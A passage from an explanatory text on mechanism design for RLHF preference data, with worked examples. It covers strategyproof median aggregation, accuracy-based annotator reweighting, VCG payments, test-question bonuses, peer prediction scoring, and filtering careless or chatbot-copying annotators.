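In the thermostat example, Ana and Ben exaggerated because the thermostat averaged their entries. Suppose a third person, who wants 20.5 degrees, moves in and the thermostat switches to the median, the middle entry. If everyone is honest, it sets the room to 20.5. Ana wants 19, but entering 17 leaves the median at 20.5, and Ben cannot raise it by entering more than 21.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to each feature's weight. Suppose three annotators have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 on humour. The developer will add humour if the combined weight is positive and remove it if the combined weight is negative.

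| | Mean weight | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest reports** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **The third annotator reports −1** | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The third annotator can exaggerate to get humour removed when the mean is used, but using the median prevents her from changing the decision. The full method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, also allows for errors in estimating people's weights.

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's answers by maximum likelihood.
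2. Around each annotator's estimated weights, draw a region that probably contains the weights she reported. The region shrinks as she answers more questions.
3. Take one possible set of weights from each annotator's region and find the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, calculate its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
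5. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward is highest.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. Uncertainty gives people a small reason to misreport. An annotator with a weak preference for humour may exaggerate it so that the developer doesn't mistake it for a dislike. With probability at least 1 − δ, her gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

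Here κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the policies that the developer might choose. It has to account for every such policy because other people's answers could lead the developer to any of them. She cannot change κ, because the developer chooses the pairs she compares. Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that this kind of misreporting, in which she exaggerates a weight but keeps its sign, does not worsen their welfare guarantee.

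### Why the median escapes the theorem

The method avoids the 1/k limit partly by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The developer can then decide on each feature separately, maximizing its level if the median weight is positive and minimizing it if the median is negative. Each decision has only two outcomes, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem restricts only rules with three or more possible outcomes.

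The assumption fails when the choice of one feature limits the choice of another. A recipe cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible, and a chatbot that suggests one dish cannot also suggest all the others. Suppose three people value the stew at 1, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively, and the curry at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The median is 0.5 for the stew and 0.6 for the curry, so the developer chooses the curry. If the first person claims that the curry is worth 0 to her, the curry's median falls to 0.2 and the developer chooses the stew, which she prefers.

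*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a related result for standard RLHF. In its setting, when annotators answer without random errors, they can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule called voting by issues, in which people vote on each issue separately. With noisy answers, RLHF stays close to this rule if everyone has a clear preference on every query the model will face. This result cannot cover the dinner example, where the meat eaters gained just by reversing their answers about the curry and the lentils. Those comparisons are not separate issues, because the curry's record against the lentils affects whether it beats the stew.

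The guarantee on welfare needs another assumption. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gap between the best welfare and the method's welfare by

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × coverage,

where coverage now concerns only the welfare-maximising policy. The first term is meant to shrink as the number of annotators grows. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean, provided that the distribution of weights has no heavy tails. This is false for a lopsided distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give humour a weight of 0.5 and 40 per cent give it −1. The mean is −0.1, so removing humour gives the highest welfare, but with many annotators the median is 0.5, so the method adds as much humour as possible. Recruiting more annotators does not help. The median can ignore a minority with a lot at stake,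 just as a majority verdict can, and the claim that the method approaches the best policy holds only if each feature's mean and median weights agree.

The second term shrinks with more comparisons per person but grows with the number of people. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, with 100 annotators and ten features, each annotator must judge ten million pairs before the term falls to 0.1. This is an upper limit, so the true loss may be much smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear how the method would perform with a realistic number of comparisons.

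### Reweighting annotators by past accuracy

A developer who works with the same annotators repeatedly can give more weight to those whose earlier answers proved accurate. In the method of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each annotator reports a probability that the first of two responses is better. The developer averages the reports, using each annotator's current weight, and trains the model on the result with direct preference optimization. The developer then observes which response customers prefer, and updates each annotator's weight:

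new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where the error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and α sets how quickly weights change. An annotator who wants as much weight as possible should report her true belief. If she believes that the first response has a 70 per cent chance of winning, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

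Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper gives an example in which an annotator gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is further off but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.6, her expected weight is 0.3 if she reports honestly but 0.6 if she reports 0.8. The paper also shows that an annotator can gain by exaggerating under Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, but the incentive is slight when α is small. At the value of α that the paper's formula gives for 50 annotators and 500 rounds, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 would do best to report about 0.71.

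The median works badly if annotators want the developer to choose their own reports. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, such annotators all converge on the same number, which may not match anyone's belief. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, annotators care about the trained policy, so they have no reason to converge this way. But an annotator who cares about the policy might exploit reweighting by answering honestly until she has a large weight, then lying about the question that matters most to her.

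### What counts as accurate

Hao and Duan's 2024 method measures accuracy against customers' choices, so it rewards annotators for predicting what customers will prefer. Predicting customers' choices is the same as reporting one's own preference only if customers share that preference, and Hao and Duan assume that each annotator believes they do.

Suppose 60 per cent of customers prefer the stew to the curry. A meat eater who always reports a probability of 1 for the stew has an average squared error of 0.4, and a vegetarian who always reports 0 has an error of 0.6. An annotator who reports 0.6 does better than either, with an error of 0.24. With α = 0.1 and many questions per round, the meat eater has about eight times the vegetarian's weight after 100 rounds. Annotators who honestly and accurately report a minority taste therefore lose influence.

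In the 2026 paper, workers answer factual questions, and the platform later checks the facts. For example, a worker reports whether a road is congested, and sensors in the road show whether she was right. Hao and Duan prove that if these checks are wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε. The method suits this setting much better because the answers can be compared with the truth, but the setting is further from asking people what they want.

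The main guarantee in both papers concerns regret, the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the most accurate annotator. The 2026 proof limits regret over T rounds with N annotators to 3√(T × ln N / 2), so the average regret per round approaches zero. With five annotators, the limit is 0.60 per round after 20 rounds and 0.12 after 500. Someone who always reports 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is weak in early rounds. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds, so 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

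### Experiments with simulated annotators

In the simulations, the method found the most accurate annotators much faster than the guarantee requires. The 2024 experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, but a computer generated the annotators' preferences and the customers' choices at random. The weights came to reflect the annotators' accuracy. Average regret fell towards zero with this method but stayed above zero with a simple average or the median.

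The 2026 paper simulated five workers over 500 rounds, and the most accurate one ended with more than 90 per cent of the total weight. In a version that consulted only one worker per round, the chance of choosing the most accurate worker rose to nearly 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds. These tests were easy because the best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth and everyone else's were off by at least 0.45.

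Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to say whether radio channels were busy or idle. The "workers" were radio receivers whose measurements supplied probabilities, and the researchers compared several ways of combining their reports over 20 rounds. Their method had the highest win rate, defined as the share of test questions that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. This measure can overstate the improvement because it does not subtract questions that only the original model got right. No people chose how to answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would make annotators more honest.

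For most questions about chatbot answers, a developer has no independent measurement to check reports against. Some crowdsourcing systems instead estimate the right answer from the workers' own reports and give more weight to workers who agree with the estimate. Hao and Duan show that a worker can get such a system to give her more weight by reporting what she expects the majority to say.

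## Paying for truthful and careful answers

Without payments, a method that nobody can manipulate may lose most of the achievable welfare. Money gives a developer another way to influence how people answer, but lying and carelessness are different problems. If an annotator misstates her preference to sway the result, the developer can charge her for changing the outcome. Others click without reading because they want to save effort and may not care how the system behaves, so the developer has to make reading worth the effort.

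### Charging people for their influence

The standard solution for people who want to sway the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Everyone states what each outcome is worth to them in money. The developer picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each person for the loss they impose on the others:

payment = the others' total value if this person had not taken part − the others' total value from the chosen outcome.

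Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a chatbot that plans one dinner for all three.

| | Stew (A) | Curry (B) | Lentils (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | $9 | $4 | $0 |
| **Ben** | $0 | $6 | $2 |
| **Cara** | $3 | $4 | $5 |
| **Total** | $12 | $14 | $7 |

The chatbot plans the curry. Without Ben, it would have planned the stew, which is worth $12 to Ana and Cara together, while the curry is worth $8 to them. Ben therefore pays the $4 difference. Ana and Cara pay nothing because the curry would still have won without either one of them.

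Without payments, Ana could claim that the stew was worth $12 to her. The stew would win, and she would get a dish worth $9 to her instead of one worth $4. Under VCG she would owe $7, because Ben and Cara would get $3 from the stew instead of $10 from the curry. That would leave her with $2, instead of the $4 she would get by being honest.

The same reasoning covers every possible lie. After payment, a person is left with her own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount that her report can't change. The developer maximises the total of all the reports, so if she reports honestly, the developer chooses the outcome that leaves her best off. *Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford's online textbook on preference learning, presents the second-price auction as a special case. If four people bid 2, 6, 4 and 1 for an item, the highest bidder wins and pays 4, which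 is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it.

### Several groups sharing one model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share a language model and the cost of training it. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then chooses the policy that maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial model.

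Without payments, honesty is almost never a group's best choice. If a group gives every answer some positive reward but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the reward of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. Suppose one group values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.5, and another group of the same size values them the other way round. The initial model gives each answer half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. If both groups are honest, the policy stays at 50–50. If the first group instead reports a value of 0 for B, the policy gives A 62 per cent of the time.

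| First group's report | Its true value from the policy | VCG payment | Value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| **Claims B is worth 0** | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The payment here follows Sun and colleagues, who adapt VCG to training by counting the KL penalty as a loss to the others. They also prove that, with a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best choice can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report does not affect. This leaves a provider little room to find a simpler rule with the same guarantee. If the provider's estimates of the reported rewards are off by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards.

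They tested the idea on Meta's Llama-2 7B, with two reward models standing in for the groups. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. Each group tried exaggerating its size or reporting more extreme preferences than it had. Both lies benefited the group when there were no payments, but with payments honesty was its best option. The experiment shows that such lies can change a real model's output enough to be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that the payments work, because the provider chose the best policy from a short list of blended models, and the theorem already guarantees that honesty is best when such a choice is exact.

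### Working out the amounts from comparisons

VCG requires people to put a price on every outcome, and few people could say what it costs them to have the heating off for an hour. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) learn these costs from paired comparisons instead. In their main example, an electricity grid needs households to shift some of their consumption. The planner asks each household which of two adjustments it would prefer, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each household's answers, and calculates the VCG payments from the estimated costs. The households receive the payments because they bear the costs.

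Estimation errors can let a household gain by misreporting, but with high probability the gain is at most proportional to 1/√K after K comparisons. Halving this limit therefore takes four times as many comparisons. An honest household can also lose up to the same amount.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues had one household answer as if its costs were higher or lower than they were. When the planner paid each household its estimated cost, the household gained up to $0.22 by exaggerating. Under VCG, none of the four lies tested gained it more than $0.03. A real household would probably not answer 1,000 questions.

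The method also assumes that the planner knows each household's choice sharpness, which matters more than usual because the rewards are measured in dollars. If a household chooses twice as sharply as the planner assumes, its estimated costs will be twice the real ones. A planner could avoid this by including money in the questions, for example, asking whether someone would rather have the curry or the stew plus two dollars.

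### Why developers rarely charge

To calculate a group's payment, the provider has to know which model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this takes eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can reuse versions of the model saved during the main run, but this loses the exact guarantee of honesty. It can also cut the extra runs short, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to a group.

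Stanford also warns about collusion and fake identities. Suppose Ana opens a second account, and each account claims that the stew is worth $20. The stew wins, and it would still have won if either one of the accounts were removed, so neither pays anything. VCG payments may also raise too little money to cover the cost of training.

Measuring value in money causes a more basic problem, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. In the Pell Grant example, the students who most need to hear about the grant could afford to bid the least.

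When thousands of people contribute comparisons, one person rarely changes the outcome, so her VCG payment and her gain from lying would both be close to zero. VCG payments are most useful when a few organisations share a model, and those organisations can also negotiate with each other directly.

### Test questions

Most paid annotators have more to gain from working quickly than from steering a model. The usual safeguard is to mix in test questions with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right.

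Suppose an annotator who guesses is right half the time, and one who reads carefully is right 80 per cent of the time. Reading costs her 5 cents' worth of effort per item, and 10 per cent of items are test questions she cannot recognise. Reading is worthwhile if

0.10 × (0.8 − 0.5) × bonus ≥ $0.05,

so the bonus for each correct test answer must be at least $1.67. A careful annotator then earns an average of 13.3 cents per item in bonuses and a guesser earns 8.3 cents, which exactly covers the cost of reading.

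Testing less often does not reduce this bill. With tests on 1 per cent of items, the bonus rises to $16.67 and the average payment stays at 13.3 cents, though an annotator's income depends more on luck. The developer can reduce the bill by deducting money for wrong answers. A bonus of 83 cents for a correct test answer and a deduction of 83 cents for a wrong one give the same incentive, but on average a guesser earns nothing and a careful annotator earns 5 cents. In practice, the deduction would have to come out of a fixed fee.

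The incentive to read carefully depends on how much reading improves accuracy. Stanford describes a course in which students earned credit for grading one another's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave everybody 80 per cent would have scored 96 per cent for accuracy, so careful grading could add very little. Near-ties between answers have a similar effect. If reading raised accuracy only from 0.5 to 0.55, the bonus would have to be $10 to make reading worthwhile.

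Test questions also need a correct answer. A developer can use pairs in which one answer has an obvious fault, such as the carpet answer that recommends bleach, but annotators may learn to spot such pairs and read only those. Neither the stew nor the curry is the correct choice, so a test that counted the stew as correct would pay vegetarians to lie. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that ordinary chatbot users are even harder to test, because the company doesn't choose what they ask about.

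### Scoring annotators against one another

Peer prediction methods pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. The simplest version pays an annotator whenever she agrees with a randomly chosen peer, which can reward conformity.

Suppose every pair contains a short answer and a long one, and annotators who read them prefer the short one 80 per cent of the time. When one annotator prefers the long answer, a peer agrees with her 40 per cent of the time. That is twice the 20 per cent rate at which annotators prefer the long answer overall, so her judgement is informative, but she would still match her peer more often by saying "short". Honest annotators agree with each other on 76 per cent of pairs, while someone who always says "short" agrees with an honest peer on 80 per cent without reading the answers.

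*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) reviews two methods that correct for this. Peer truth serum divides the payment for agreement by how common the answer is, so agreeing on a rare answer pays more. Agreement on "long" earns 1/0.2 = 5, and on "short" 1/0.8 = 1.25. Correlated agreement subtracts a penalty when an annotator's answer to one question matches her peer's answer to a different question. This cancels out the agreement that comes from always giving the same answer. The table shows the average score per question when the peer is honest.

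| Strategy | Simple agreement | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| **Always "short"** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Always "long"** | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both methods need many questions, or advance knowledge of how common each answer is. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can work with a single question, because it also asks each person to predict how others will answer. Part of the score is

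log(actual share who gave your answer ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 30 per cent choose the long answer and the predicted share was 20 per cent, choosing it earns log(1.5) = 0.41. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do, so each person expects the others to underestimate how many share her view. An honest minority answer can therefore score well. The guarantee requires a large group of people who share the same background beliefs about the population, and everyone has to answer an extra question.

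### Bonuses that depend on a threshold

Under these methods, honest answers earn the highest score on average, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. Many employers instead pay a bonus to anyone who scores above a cutoff. Suppose an annotator answers one question under peer truth serum and gets a bonus only for the top score of 5. An honest annotator gets the bonus 8 per cent of the time, when she and her peer both prefer the long answer, while an annotator who always says "long" gets it 20 per cent of the time.

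Zhang and colleagues therefore require the stronger condition that an honest annotator be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given cutoff. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. When it holds, honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, regardless of how pay depends on the score.

One way to achieve it is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, the honest annotator's average of 1.25 out of 5 becomes a 25 per cent chance, and always saying "long" gives 20 per cent. Lotteries make pay noisier, so it reflects effort less closely, but holding a separate lottery for each question reduces the noise.

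Their own method, enforced agreement, avoids lotteries. The developer decides in advance that, for example, 80 of 100 answers will count as "short". If an annotator says "short" more often than that, the developer flips randomly chosen "short" answers to "long" until 80 remain, and then pays for simple agreement with a peer. Someone who always says "short" has 20 answers flipped and agrees with her peer on 68 per cent of questions, while an honest annotator stays close to 76 per cent. The full guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers, so it would not hold for an interface that also allows ties.

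In a simulation of 50 workers, using correlations estimated from real labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The simulated workers responded perfectly to incentives, but real workers may not.

For paired comparisons, the advantage is probably smaller. If the developer randomises the order, "left" and "right" each win about half the time, and paying for simple agreement no longer rewards clicking on the same side. But annotators can still see which answer is shorter. If they all picked the shorter one without reading further, they would agree every time, and any of these methods applied to "left" and "right" would pay them more than honest readers. The developer can correct for this by labelling the answers "short" and "long", but only if she has realised that annotators might use length as a shortcut.

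Simple agreement, peer truth serum and enforced agreement also rely on people's judgements being positively related. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer meat dishes, the rest prefer vegetable dishes, and the interface records each choice as "left" or "right". A vegetarian agrees with a random peer about 40 per cent of the time if she answers honestly, and about 60 per cent of the time if she votes against her own taste. These three methods would therefore pay her to hide the preference that the developer is trying to learn. Correlated agreement can handle opposite tastes because it first estimates which answers tend to occur together, but the developer would need a separate estimate for vegetarians paired with meat eaters.

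Many peer prediction methods require advance knowledge of how annotators' answers are related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts without this knowledge, learns it over many rounds, and lowers payments as the estimates improve. With high probability, honest work stays the best choice throughout, provided that annotators think only about the current round. Stanford concludes that test questions and simple measures of agreement are often more practical for language model data, since annotators may not work out what a complicated payment rule rewards.

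### Finding careless users without paying them

A developer can also leave pay alone and estimate who is reliable from the answers themselves. Cai and Li do this for chatbot users, who occasionally see two answers to their question and click on the better one. They propose generating the two answers with models of unequal quality. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, then

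P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + attentiveness × (μ − ½),

where attentiveness runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. With μ = 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62 per cent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

The estimate of one user's attentiveness is rough. After 50 comparisons from someone who clicks at random, its standard error is about 0.29 when μ is 0.74 and 0.15 when μ is 0.98. Cai and Li therefore combine each user's record with an estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users. The developer also has to know μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 makes the same choices as one with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs.

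The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers. The 20 per cent of users who seemed least attentive were removed, and a model was trained on the rest with direct preference optimization. In four tests, this raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. A further comparison varied the gap between the two models that wrote the answers.

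| μ | No filter | Filter by estimated attentiveness | Filter by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.98** | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| **0.74** | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| **0.50** | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, the filter can't tell attentive users from careless ones. The simulated users also fitted the method's main assumption, that every attentive user prefers the stronger model equally often. If that model writes longer answers, an attentive user who prefers short ones may pick it only half the time, and the developer will discard her data as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account when win rates differ, but the developer then needs a separate μ for each group.

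### Learning rewards and reliability together

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and each worker's reliability together, using a Bradley–Terry model with a separate choice sharpness for each worker. They fit it by expectation–maximisation, a step-by-step form of maximum likelihood, after adding auxiliary variables that make the logistic formula easier to optimise. They prove that the procedure converges under certain conditions, and report that on real and synthetic datasets it outperformed several alternatives and coped well with spammers and malicious workers.

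The model assumes that everyone has the same rewards. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the stew over the curry nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent, all vegetarians, choose the curry nine times in ten. The stew wins 58 per cent of the comparisons, so ordinary Bradley–Terry puts its reward 0.32 above the curry's. A model with individual sharpness can fit the data better by treating the vegetarians as unreliable. If it sets their sharpness to zero, their answers stop counting and the stew leads by 2.2. If the model also allows negative sharpness, to account for malicious workers, it fits the data perfectly by counting every vegetarian vote for the curry as a vote for the stew.

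Repeating questions can help distinguish careless annotators from those with different preferences, because a careless annotator often contradicts herself, while a vegetarian asked to compare meals keeps choosing the one without meat. If a group of annotators consistently disagrees with the rest, the developer should estimate a separate reward function for that group before discarding anyone's answers.

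### When a language model does the work

An annotator can also save effort by giving the task to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. The study was small, and it did not measure how many annotators use chatbots for comparisons, where a click leaves fewer traces than writing does. But a comparison is at least as easy to paste into a chatbot, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

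Most of the safeguards above would miss annotators who copy a chatbot's answers, and some would reward them. A chatbot can pass test questions in which one answer has obvious faults, and it will usually prefer the answer from the stronger of two models. Copying also makes annotators agree with one another more often. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other, and with a particular chatbot, on 70 per cent of pairs. If a third of annotators copy that chatbot, each copier agrees with a random peer 80 per cent of the time, while an honest annotator still does so 70 per cent of the time. Paying for simple agreement would therefore pay copiers more, and a method that estimates reliability jointly with rewards would tend to give their answers more weight. The fitted reward would then move towards the chatbot's preferences and away from the human preferences the developer had paid for.
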